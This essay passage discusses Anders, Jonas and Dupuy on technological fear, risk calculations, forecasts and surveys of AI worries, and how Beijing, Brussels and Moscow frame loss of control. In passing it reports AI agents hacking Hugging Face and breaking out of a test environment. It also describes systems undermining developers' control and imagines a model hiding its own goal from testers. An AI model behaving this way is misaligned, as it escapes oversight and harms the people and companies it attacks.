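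Anders feared that ashamed people would hand over their decisions to machines. His example was the Korean War, though his readers give different versions of the story. Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, describes General Douglas MacArthur feeding data into a computer to find out whether the United States should intervene. Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* says MacArthur lost control of strategic decisions to an "electronic brain". Historians usually attribute the main decisions to President Truman and his advisers, so the story is better evidence of what worried Anders than of what happened in Korea. Anders argued that a computer could count only what people could express in figures, and so reduced dead civilians to an entry under losses.

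Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* applies this to current AI and quotes Anders on machines that "assume responsibility" while people stand by, "washing their hands in innocence". People today probably hand decisions to machines more often for convenience than out of shame. The result is much the same if a manager fires someone on a program's advice and nobody feels they made the decision.

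### What Anders wrote about computers in 1980

In *The Obsolescence of Man, Volume II* (1980), Anders returned to computers. He wrote that a computer could process in one second a thousand times more data than a thousand people could process, or use, in a thousand hours. Processing that much data would take a billion hours of human work. Anders had first described the Promethean gap as the gap between what people make and what they can imagine. He now extended it to include the gap between what they make and what they can use, and wrote that people were desperately looking for questions to fit the answers they already had.

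Anders compared humanity to a condemned man in *The Thousand and One Nights* who will be spared if he can eat a hundred loaves of bread. The man can't, and dies. He added that modern people set the loaves in front of themselves.

He was wrong to expect a shortage of uses, because AI companies now want more computing power than they can get. But his comparison describes the difficulty of checking AI quite well. A person reading 250 words a minute reads 120,000 words in eight hours. A hundred AI agents, each writing 50 words a second, produce that many in 24 seconds. Either most of their work goes unread or other machines read it, and then someone has to decide whether to trust those machines.

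In the same introduction, Anders wrote that people now treat whatever is possible as compulsory, an idea close to Ellul's automatic choice. He also expected industry to make workers superfluous, even though nobody wanted to put them out of work, and mentioned that Kawasaki was already boasting of an unmanned factory.

### Fear as a way of finding out

Jonas (1903–1993) met Anders in the 1920s at a seminar in Freiburg, and they stayed friends for life. Grelz found letters from 1974 in which Jonas apologised for coming too close to Anders's arguments in a new book. Anders, who was a year older, replied that he was proud of Jonas as a son is proud of his father.

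Jonas had already argued in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972) that people have a duty to know enough about the effects of their actions to match the power of those actions. With modern technology they can't meet that duty, because the effects spread further than anyone can predict. In his main book, published in German in 1979, he proposed using fear to make up for some of the missing knowledge, a method of discovery he called the heuristics of fear.

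Fear can help people discover what they value, because they recognise a loss more easily than they can describe a good. Few parents could define a good childhood, but many would know at once that something was missing if they saw a child who confided only in a chatbot. Jonas therefore thought that moral philosophers should consult people's fears before their wishes.

Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, sets out two duties that follow. People must first work out what distant harm a technology might do, using the best available science and their imagination. They must then let the thought of that harm affect them. Jonas distinguished the resulting fear from the kind Thomas Hobbes described, which seizes anyone who faces a violent death. Nobody automatically fears for people who will live 200 years from now, so the fear Jonas had in mind takes practice.

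Jonas added the rule that when the stakes are this high and predictions this poor, decisions should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one. He based this rule on the principle that nobody may ever gamble with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole".

The word "essence" extends the ban to futures in which everyone survives. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* raises the case of descendants who have lost their dignity and don't complain. Jonas answered that their silence would be the gravest accusation. This is a forceful reply to anyone who thinks the descendants' contentment settles the matter, but it also makes his position impossible to refute by asking them, because both complaints and silence would count against us.

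### Where caution and expected value disagree

Suppose a government has to decide whether to allow an AI system that would probably cure many diseases but might kill everyone.

| Option | Probability | Outcome | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 99% | 500 million lives saved | 495 million − 80 million = **415 million** |
| | 1% | all 8 billion people die | |
| Hold back | 100% | nothing changes | **0** |

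Someone who maximises expected value would build the system, but Jonas would forbid it even if the cures saved ten times as many people.

A calculation of this kind can favour either taking the risk or refusing it, depending on its assumptions. In 2024 the economist Charles Jones published one in which AI speeds up economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. Under one standard assumption about how much people value extra income, it was worth accepting roughly a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income mattered somewhat less to people who were already rich, the acceptable risk fell to a few per cent or to nothing. Economists consider both assumptions reasonable, so the choice between them seems a weak basis for deciding whether to risk human extinction.

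The disagreement with Jonas also depends on whom one counts. The table includes only people alive now. With Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ possible future people, a 1% risk means an expected loss of 10¹⁴ lives, so holding back has a much higher expected value. Expected-value reasoning can therefore lead to the same decision as the ban. But Bostrom would change his mind if someone showed that building the system lowered the total risk of extinction, whereas Jonas objects to the bet itself.

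Jonas did make an exception for smaller bets. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he allows a statesman to risk a whole nation's existence if it would otherwise be destroyed, but not to improve a life that is already bearable. AI companies that promise cures are offering an improvement, so they could not use this exception. Companies that claim they must build AI before a more reckless rival does are closer to the statesman, but they are risking everyone's existence, and the exception covers only a nation's.

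Many people regard Jonas's book as the foundation of the precautionary principle. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Is the Precautionary Principle Helpful* quotes a version that requires whoever proposes a risky activity to prove it safe. Like Zhao's rule against gambling with humanity, Jonas's ban can forbid every choice. It would forbid both developing AI and holding back if holding back left a 0.1% chance of a pandemic that kills everyone and that AI would have prevented. Comparing worst cases doesn't help either, because everyone dies in the worst case of both choices.

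One could then pick the option with the smaller chance of extinction, which here is holding back, with a 0.1% chance instead of 1%. Bostrom proposed nearly the same rule of thumb in 2013, though his covers every existential catastrophe, not just extinction. Choosing the smaller chance of extinction is probably the best repair for Jonas's rule, but it requires probabilities that Jonas thought nobody could supply. Anyone who followed it strictly would also let 500 million people die to reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion.

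People can also fear the wrong danger. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths in the following year. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* raises a similar worry about AI, that frightened people may do more damage than the machines would have. Comparing death rates would have helped the drivers, but there are no such figures for superintelligence.

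Jonas also wondered whether only a well-meaning tyranny could make people consume less, perhaps with the help of what Plato called a noble lie. Dinneen generously reads these passages as another use of fear, meant to make readers act while they can still do so freely. Whether or not Dinneen is right, a rule that permits no risk to humanity gives a ruler a very strong argument for removing any limit on his own power.

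### A warning that makes itself false

Jonas wrote that people prophesy doom to prevent it, and that it would be very unjust to mock them later because nothing happened. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting programs that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and many people concluded that the alarm had been foolish. Some of the spending probably was unnecessary, but nobody could tell how much from how little went wrong.

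Dupuy, in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* ("The paradoxes of the prophecy of doom"), an essay from 2020, finds a logical problem in the situation. Dupuy, a French philosopher who taught at the École polytechnique and Stanford, describes it roughly like this:

people believe the warning → they act → the disaster doesn't happen → the warning was false

A prophet of doom therefore succeeds only if the prophecy proves false. An ordinary conditional warning avoids this problem. Dupuy's example is Bison futé, the French traffic service, which tells drivers how bad the roads will be unless they change their plans. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also a conditional warning.

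Dupuy wants more than a conditional warning because he thinks people don't believe in disasters that are only possible, even when they know the facts. He made this argument in a 2002 book whose title means "For an enlightened catastrophism", and he often retells a parable by Anders. In it, Noah has warned his neighbours about the flood for years without effect. One day he puts on mourning clothes and weeps in the street for people who will die tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his door and offers to help build an ark, so that the deaths Noah is mourning may never happen.

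Noah treats the flood as something that has already happened. Dupuy calls this way of thinking projected time. People usually picture the future as a tree, with a branch for each choice. In projected time there is one future, and people take it as fixed even though they know that their own actions produce it. What they expect and what they do must then fit together in a circle:

the future people expect → what they do now → the future that arrives = the future they expected

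If *x* is the forecast and *R*(*x*) is what happens once people have heard it, the circle closes only when

*x* = *R*(*x*).

Mathematicians call such an *x* a fixed point. Dupuy's positive example is French economic planning after the war. Officials, employers and unions agreed on a picture of the future economy that was attractive and credible enough for them to work towards, and their work helped make it true.

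Doom is harder. If everyone expects certain disaster and acts, it doesn't come. If everyone expects certain safety and relaxes, it does. Neither forecast closes the circle, but one in between can. Suppose the risk is 50% when nobody gives a warning, and each percentage point in the public forecast makes people careful enough to reduce the risk by four points. Then

*R*(*x*) = 50 − 4*x*,

and a forecast of 10% is correct, because 50 − 40 = 10. If people reacted more strongly and each point reduced the risk by 49, the correct forecast would be 1%. It can never be zero, since a forecast of zero would put the risk back at 50%.

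Dupuy's own solution has the same structure. He would announce a future in which people only narrowly avoid the catastrophe, so that the threat of it keeps them careful. He compares this to a court that publishes a dissenting opinion alongside its ruling. He would give the catastrophe as little weight as possible, but not zero. He calls it absurd to treat the disaster as certain, though readers often think he recommends this. He criticises the French "collapsologists", who study the coming collapse of industrial society, for treating it as certain. One of them, the former minister Yves Cochet, wrote in 2019 that collapse was certain by about 2030 and that people could hardly alter its course. Dupuy thinks such certainty discourages people and so helps to bring the collapse about. Declerck and Macraigne (2025) argue in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time* that the dispute rests largely on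 a misunderstanding.

He would reject the percentages above, because he thinks probabilities are divided among alternatives and a fixed future has none. But the circle also works with ordinary probabilities. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it, as long as they react smoothly. In practice, nobody knows *R*, which here is how governments would respond to a given warning about AI, so nobody knows which forecast would turn out to be true.

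Dupuy believes the Cold War worked in something like this way. The world came close to nuclear war several dozen times, and Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, put its survival down to luck. Dupuy suggests that the near misses themselves kept people frightened enough to be careful. Perhaps they did, but any of them could have ended in war. If each of 30 near misses had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of surviving them all was 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, which is far too low to justify planning to govern AI the same way.

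### Optimism in the fog

Dupuy also has an argument about why people can be most confident just before a disaster, and it doesn't require them to be stupid. Dupuy (2022), in *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement* ("Not with a bang but a long whimper"), borrows it from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot. A sailor sets out in thick fog across a body of water that may be a pond, a lake or an ocean. Suppose the chance that the crossing takes longer than *t* days is

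P(*T* > *t*) = 1/*t*², for *t* of at least 1.

The expected time remaining then equals the time already spent. After ten days at sea the sailor should expect ten more, and after a hundred days a hundred more. When the shore appears, he has more reason than ever to think it is far away. Dupuy suspects that Bernard Madoff felt like this as his fraud kept growing.

An AI company that releases one model after another without a catastrophe may reason like the sailor. Whether that reasoning is sound depends on the kind of uncertainty. A healthy 90-year-old has survived every day so far, but can expect fewer years ahead than at 50. Each new model is also more capable than the last, so the safety of earlier models is weaker evidence about the next one than the sailor's safe days on the same lake are about tomorrow.

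### Engineers who want to be surprised

Dupuy argued in a 2007 article on nanotechnology that some engineers now aim to lose control of what they make, whereas people usually describe loss of control over AI as an accident. He contrasts these engineers with the sorcerer's apprentice, who lost control of his broom through incompetence. Engineers used to succeed when a machine did what they had planned, but researchers who set up self-organising systems hope their creations will surprise them, and count it as success when this happens. Dupuy quotes Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired*, who held that a technology is powerful in proportion to how far it is out of control.

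This fits much of AI research. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move that it calculated a human would play about once in 10,000 times, and its developers were delighted. A company that wants a model to find a new proof or drug is paying for a result its staff could not have predicted.

However, wanting an unexpected result is different from wanting an unexpected goal. AlphaGo's move was a surprise, but its aim was to win at Go, as its makers intended. OpenAI did not want its agents to hack into Hugging Face. Mathematicians can safely enjoy a surprising proof because they can check it. Developers do seek surprise, as Dupuy says, but most want it only within limits. His argument is strongest where training produces both kinds of surprise, because the methods that let a system find its own way to a result also let it find ways that nobody would have allowed.

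### What a number adds

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He gave a time frame but no probability, so a listener could take "high" to mean 20% or 70%, and a government might respond very differently to each.

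Christiano had been more exact in 2023, when he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in that time at 46%. The last figure is more than twice the others because it includes disasters in which AI never takes over. He could not have made this distinction so clearly by saying only that he was afraid. He also warned that his answers changed from day to day and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure.

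Numbers also make disagreements visible. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported when its panel expected AI to beat very good professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) said 2047. These are not forecasts of doom, and AI might take over without being better at every job. But someone who expects a takeover by 2029 and someone who expects such AI around 2050 would be unlikely to recommend the same policy, even if both were equally frightened.

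Forecasts also let people check who was right. In a tournament the same institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Participants also estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters said 2.3% and experts said 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had greatly underestimated progress. But the institute found no link between how accurate participants were on such near-term questions and how worried they were about extinction.

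The extinction forecasts are almost impossible to score. If humanity survives the next ten years, that will favour a forecaster who gave extinction a 1% chance over one who gave it 10% by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Betting markets have the same problem, because a bet on extinction cannot pay out. Dupuy reports a similar remark by the investor Peter Thiel, who said that investors have no reason to think about the end of capitalism because nothing they owned would matter afterwards.

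Human-IST's *AI going rogue* (2026) summarises a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI. Jascha Bareis and colleagues, who conducted the review, found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of tipping points. A percentage can make a guess look like a measurement. It can also become small talk, as when some people in the AI industry ask one another for their "p(doom)", their personal probability of catastrophe. Anders would have recognised this as a way of mentioning the end of the world without imagining it. Ten per cent of eight billion people is 800 million, but most readers will feel about the same at that figure as they would at 80 million, just as the people in the bird experiment did.

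Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on frightening messages, mostly about health, and reported in 2015 that such messages changed attitudes and behaviour. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do. These findings support Jonas and partly support Dupuy's complaint about prophets who leave their listeners nothing to do. But a smoker who reads a health warning can quit that evening, and most people who fear an AI takeover have no comparable step.

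Jonas's method is also useful before anyone estimates a probability, because a panel can only estimate an answer to a question that somebody has thought to ask. The 2022 tournament included a question about extinction from AI because people had spent years imagining it in detail. It did not include one about a population that is alive and comfortable but can no longer tell when its machines are wrong.

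## What publics, researchers and governments say they fear

Recent surveys show how many people worry that they will lose their jobs, that they will forget how to think, or that machines will take control. These worries roughly match the arguments of the Marxists, Stiegler and Bostrom, respectively, though pollsters don't ask whether people fear enframing or the automatic subject.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

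In June 2026 the British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third of them placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Loss of human control over advanced AI was one of the most common fears, along with unemployment and misuse, and many people described AI that "takes control". The fear of losing control was once confined to a small English-language community and is now widespread, though the poll can't show whether respondents had Bostrom's argument or a film in mind.

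Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* asked people in 25 countries in 2025 the milder question of whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI's Global Impact* reports that a median of 34% were more concerned, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. About half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, compared with only 16% of South Koreans.

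Small differences in the question can change a country's place in the ranking. Brazilians were among the most worried people in Pew's survey, but among the most hopeful a year later when Public First asked whether AI would make society better or worse. Someone can dislike AI in daily life and still expect it to help the country. The terms used for AI also affect the answers. Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* reports that 51% of people in a 16-country poll had confidence in AI for specific tasks such as translation or filtering spam, but that confidence fell when the questions mentioned "artificial general intelligence" or "super intelligence".

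One way around this is to let people name their own fears. In December 2025, 80,508 users of Anthropic's Claude, from 159 countries, agreed to an interview with a version of the model. The interviewer asked whether AI could develop in any way that went against what they valued, and Claude then sorted the answers, often under several headings. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* gives these shares:

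| Worry | Share of users |
|---|---|
| AI is unreliable | 26.7% |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| People lose autonomy or become passive | 21.9% |
| People lose the ability to think | 16.3% |
| Life or creative work loses its meaning | 11.7% |
| Existential risk, including uncontrollable or misaligned AI | 6.7% |

Few people mentioned a takeover unprompted. More than three times as many worried about losing their autonomy, which is closer to gradual disempowerment. Of those who raised the loss of thinking skills, nearly half said they had already seen it happen, and teachers were at least two and a half times as likely as the average user to report having seen it. This gives some support to Stiegler and Alombert, though the evidence is people's impressions rather than test results.

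These people had all chosen to use Claude, and the interviewer asked about their hopes first, so they were probably more favourable to AI than the general public. But *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), from the polling company Morning Consult, also found that people worried more about misinformation, unemployment and privacy than about threats to civilisation.

### What a country's average hides

Pew's median counts each country once, so Greece has the same weight as India. Neither Pew nor Public First polled people in China, the country that writers on this subject most often compare with the United States. Polls that include China usually recruit online, so they tend to miss people who are old, rural or poor.

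Averages also combine fears that have little to do with one another. Mengchen Dong, Jane Conway and colleagues separated some of them by asking 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI in six occupations, including judge, doctor and care worker. They asked which human qualities, such as fairness or warmth, each job needs and whether AI could have them. The mismatch between the two answers predicted how much people in each country feared AI in that job. People in almost every country feared AI judges most. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China.

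Indians were therefore among the most fearful people in this study and among the most hopeful in Public First's poll. These results are compatible, because a person can expect AI to make India richer and still not want it to decide a court case. But there is no single answer to how afraid Indians are of AI.

Public First found Nigerians the most hopeful of those it polled, but this doesn't refute Birhane or Mhlambi, because someone who shares their objections may still expect to benefit from using AI. Users in sub-Saharan Africa were also about twice as likely as North Americans to tell Anthropic's interviewer that they had no concerns. Anthropic suggests that AI may not have affected these users' work yet, in which case their answers could change quickly.

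### Do Asian religions make people less afraid?

Many writers say that people in East Asia are calmer about AI because of Daoism, Buddhism or Shinto. Bing Song, who directs the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, made a careful version of this claim in the magazine Noema.

She argues first that none of China's three main traditions puts human beings at the top of the universe. In the *Book of Changes*, humanity stands between heaven and earth and flourishes by following nature. Buddhists hold that all sentient beings have the Buddha's nature. Daoist stories are full of immortals who are more capable than people, so a digital being could be just one more. Second, the *Book of Changes* treats constant change as normal, which makes an uncertain future less alarming. Third, all three traditions teach self-examination. Chinese philosophers therefore tend to look for the danger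 first in human greed and rivalry, and only then in machines.

Although Song gives reasons for Chinese philosophers' calm about AI, she also reports that many fear for human autonomy and purpose, and that Confucians seem the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly threaten children's duties to their parents. She notes that because AI isn't natural, respect for nature could be a reason to suppress it. The same doctrine can therefore make people either calmer or more hostile, so it can't by itself explain the calm. Many of these philosophers also doubt that machines will become more intelligent than people, which Song gives as a reason unrelated to religion, but that doubt is harder to maintain after the proofs of 2026.

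*Machine Decision Is Not Final*, a book on AI in China excerpted in Big Think (2025), replies to Song that early Daoists often condemned machines. In the *Zhuangzi*, a gardener carries water in a jar and refuses a faster device because he believes that people who use cunning machines come to have cunning hearts. Buddhists, however, were among the first to adopt printing, and some now use robot monks. With texts this varied, one could find an ancient reason for almost any attitude toward machines. The excerpt adds that a story about natural harmony between Chinese thought and AI is useful to companies and the state.

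Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* offers a different explanation, based on recent history. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million people had lost jobs in China's state sector, while others were growing rich in the factories and technology companies of the south. The anthropologist Xiang Biao says people came away with a "last bus" mentality, the belief that if they miss the current opportunity, they will miss everything. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install an AI agent, OpenClaw, on their phones.

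Over 85% of Chinese respondents agree that AI does more good than harm, compared with under 45% of Americans, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. As Asterisk argues, someone might agree out of enthusiasm or out of fear of being left behind, and the answer doesn't show which. People in China also hear less bad news about AI, because censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes.

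Researchers could test these explanations against each other. If religion matters, practising Buddhists in China should be calmer than their non-religious neighbours. If the layoffs matter, people in the north-east, where they were worst, should differ from people in the Pearl River Delta, where incomes rose fastest. Comparisons between countries already cast doubt on religion as the main cause. Turkey had one of the lowest levels of fear in the 20-country study and Nigeria was the most hopeful country in Public First's poll, yet neither has a significant Daoist or Buddhist tradition. Rapid economic growth, or the hope of it, would explain more of the differences between countries.

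The version of the claim about Japan, usually called techno-animism, holds that people raised among Shinto shrines, where a rock or a tree can house a spirit, readily accept robots as companions. The entrepreneur Joi Ito argued along these lines in a well-known 2018 essay in *Wired*. Japanese robots in fiction are often friendly, and many owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo have held Buddhist funerals for them. But in 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published a survey of 467 people from seven countries that found the Japanese less positive about robots than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans the most positive. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites a later survey in which Japanese respondents opposed using AI to bring up children.

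About 34.5% of Claude users in East Asia had a neutral or negative view of AI, the same share as in North America, but their worries differed. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, so the East Asian users were mostly from elsewhere in the region. Only 7% of them mentioned surveillance, the lowest share of any region, while 18% mentioned losing the ability to think and 13% a loss of meaning, so many evidently share Zhao's fear of spiritual poverty under a benevolent AI.

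### Control over AI or connection with it

The best-known experiment on the subject, *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024), draws on cultural psychology and doesn't mention religion. It distinguishes between two models of the self. People with an independent model see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings, while people with an interdependent model see themselves as part of their surroundings, which also act on them. The researchers expected the first group to want control over AI and the second to want connection with it.

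The study used answers from 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each person read about one of six imaginary AI systems, such as one that teaches or one that manages a home. They then rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to have control over what the AI does and to have a sense of connection with it. European Americans rated control 0.49 points higher than Chinese participants did, and connection 1.20 points lower. African Americans' ratings fell between the other two groups' on both.

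The researchers also offered nine pairs of descriptions and asked which fitted people's ideal AI. The following shares chose the option that gave AI more influence:

| Ideal AI | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| deals with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

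These differences are large, and the last row would worry anyone who fears misaligned goals. But the Chinese respondents seem to have wanted both control and connection. The published differences and overall averages imply that they rated control about 3.7 out of 5, almost the same as connection.

The groups also overlapped a good deal. If answers in each group follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the group averages differ by *D*, then a random member of the higher group gives the higher rating with probability

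Φ(*D* / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution. For control, *D* is 0.49 and σ about 0.92, which gives 65%. For connection the figure is 78%. A coin toss would give 50%, so knowing which group someone belongs to says only a little about how much control they want.

There are other reasons for caution. The Chinese participants were about nine years younger than the European Americans, and 70% of them were men. A third of them failed the attention checks, compared with about a tenth of the European Americans, though the results were the same when those who failed were included. Most importantly, Ge and colleagues asked about an *ideal* AI, and someone who would like a friendly, autonomous machine may be just as frightened as anyone else of a hostile one.

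In a 2025 study by Dunigan Folk and colleagues, Chinese and Japanese adults expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than Americans did, apparently because they were more inclined to treat technology as humanlike. This supports the earlier result about connection, but the study didn't test the result about control, which is the one that is relevant to catastrophe.

### What 81 papers on existential risk assume

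For their review of academic papers, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who work in Germany and Switzerland, searched two large databases, Scopus and Web of Science, in September 2024. They searched for terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction" together with AI, and found 233 entries. After they removed duplicates, papers in other languages and papers that barely discussed the subject, 81 remained. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

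Many of the papers present AI as a rival to humans and measure its progress by contests such as chess, Go and benchmark tests. Many, including Zhao's, also link loss of control to the moment machines become conscious or self-aware, usually without explaining how that would happen. Hardly any discuss who owns the machines, where the chips and electricity come from, or what governments might do. Leggett's comparison of corporations to a superintelligence is one of the few exceptions.

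The criticism about consciousness is fair to those papers but doesn't affect Bostrom's argument. The complaint about ownership and politics is more serious, because Marxists and writers on gradual disempowerment treat both as causes of the danger rather than background to it.

However, the reviewers' search method contributed to the narrowness they found. A French philosopher writing about proletarianisation, or a Chinese philosopher writing about *shengsheng*, has little reason to use the English phrase "existential risk". The reviewers acknowledge that critics seem to publish elsewhere. Other traditions aren't entirely absent, since the reviewers did find one paper that applies the Catholic theologian Romano Guardini's ideas to what it calls evil machines.

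Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that regulators should prioritize. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because a danger can be large even if many papers argue for it badly. They also give weight to a paper's prediction that progress would slow as research became less productive, but AI has since advanced very quickly. Their literature search ended before any AI agent had broken out of a test environment to hack a company.

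Campaigners' documents can carry narrow assumptions into policy. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three such documents and argue that each describes the future as more or less settled, and so leaves governments with few choices. The documents come from Soares and Yudkowsky's institute, the investor Marc Andreessen, and DAIR, a research institute that studies the harm AI does to marginalised people. The criticism is true of Andreessen, who thinks technology can solve every material problem, but it is a strange one to make of the other two. Soares and Yudkowsky call for a halt, and DAIR for a right to refuse harmful systems, and both demands make sense only if people can still change course.

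### "Loss of control" in Beijing, Brussels and Moscow

Chinese officials now often use the phrase "loss of control". In September 2024, a national standards committee issued the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which listed the risk that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. That sentence combines instrumental convergence with Zhao's idea of a self-conscious machine. Version 2.0, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. The framework is guidance, not law, but it includes a danger that Leo XIV's encyclical leaves out.

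Version 2.0 also uses the phrase for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In this use, the people who misuse the knowledge are out of control, and the AI may be doing exactly what they ask.

China's leaders have used similar language. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection from Soares and Yudkowsky's institute, quotes President Xi Jinping telling a 2026 forum that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition between countries to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI wants an international halt and chose quotations that make one look possible, so the collection can't show how often Chinese leaders say such things or how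 much these concerns matter to them compared with economic growth.

*How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, a 2024 survey, found that the students worried most about surveillance, then misinformation, then existential risk. About 61% thought AI would not develop safely unless China and the United States cooperated.

Scientists from the two countries have been more precise than their governments. Since 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power unduly, or deceive its makers. In Shanghai in July 2025 they warned that some systems already showed signs of undermining their developers' attempts to control them.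 Because they described specific behaviour instead of using a slogan, the Chinese and Western signatories clearly meant the same thing.

The European Union comes closest to this in an official text. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence warning about extinction to the European Parliament. A year later the Commission chose Bengio to chair one of the groups drafting a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. The code appeared in July 2025. It defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment, deception and self-replication among the possible causes. Bareis and colleagues cite the speech and the appointment as signs that talk of extinction is shaping policy. They are right about the influence, but the code also covers cyberattacks and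 manipulation, and most of the EU's AI Act deals with ordinary harms such as unfair decisions about jobs and credit.

Vladimir Putin described a different danger at a conference in Moscow in November 2023. He complained that AI systems trained on Western data ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture, and said that a foreign monopoly on such systems in Russia would be dangerous and unacceptable. He wanted Russia to build its own, which would do little to address Kutyrev's fear that machines would replace living people everywhere.

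### Who decides what the danger is

Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks such differences are no accident. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) asks why scientists and ministers keep agreeing that AI threatens everyone and then go back to competing. Dong's answer is that defining the risk has become part of the competition. The blast of a nuclear weapon can be measured, but nobody can yet prove to everyone which danger from AI is the greatest, so each party can promote the one that suits it. If the main danger comes from "frontier models", the American companies that build them become indispensable partners in controlling it. If it is untrustworthy AI, Europe's experience as a regulator counts for more. China calls AI safety a global public good, which implies that a few rich countries shouldn't set the rules.

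The argument helps explain why a government might choose one warning over another, but the national labels already poorly match what leaders say. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, while China's president now speaks of loss of control. Dong also accepts that constructed risks can be real. The proposed remedy is for countries to try different rules and learn from one another. This works well for problems like unfair hiring software, but badly for a failure that would reach every country at once and might leave nobody to learn from it.

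Officials and alignment researchers can use the same words for different fears. In Chinese policy, "secure and controllable" technology has long meant technology that foreign suppliers can't cut off and that the authorities can supervise. An alignment researcher would consider an American chatbot under control if it obeyed its developer perfectly, but Putin would not, and Chinese regulators might not either. If a Chinese or Russian laboratory built a model that repeated every official position but hid a goal of its own, it would satisfy a censor but alarm the scientists who met in Shanghai.

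Xi's sentence fits both meanings, and the measures he listed would serve either purpose. A government's response would show which meaning it has in mind if testers caught its most capable domestic model deceiving them. A government that feared what alignment researchers fear would stop using the model, even if it was profitable, politically compliant and ahead of every foreign rival.
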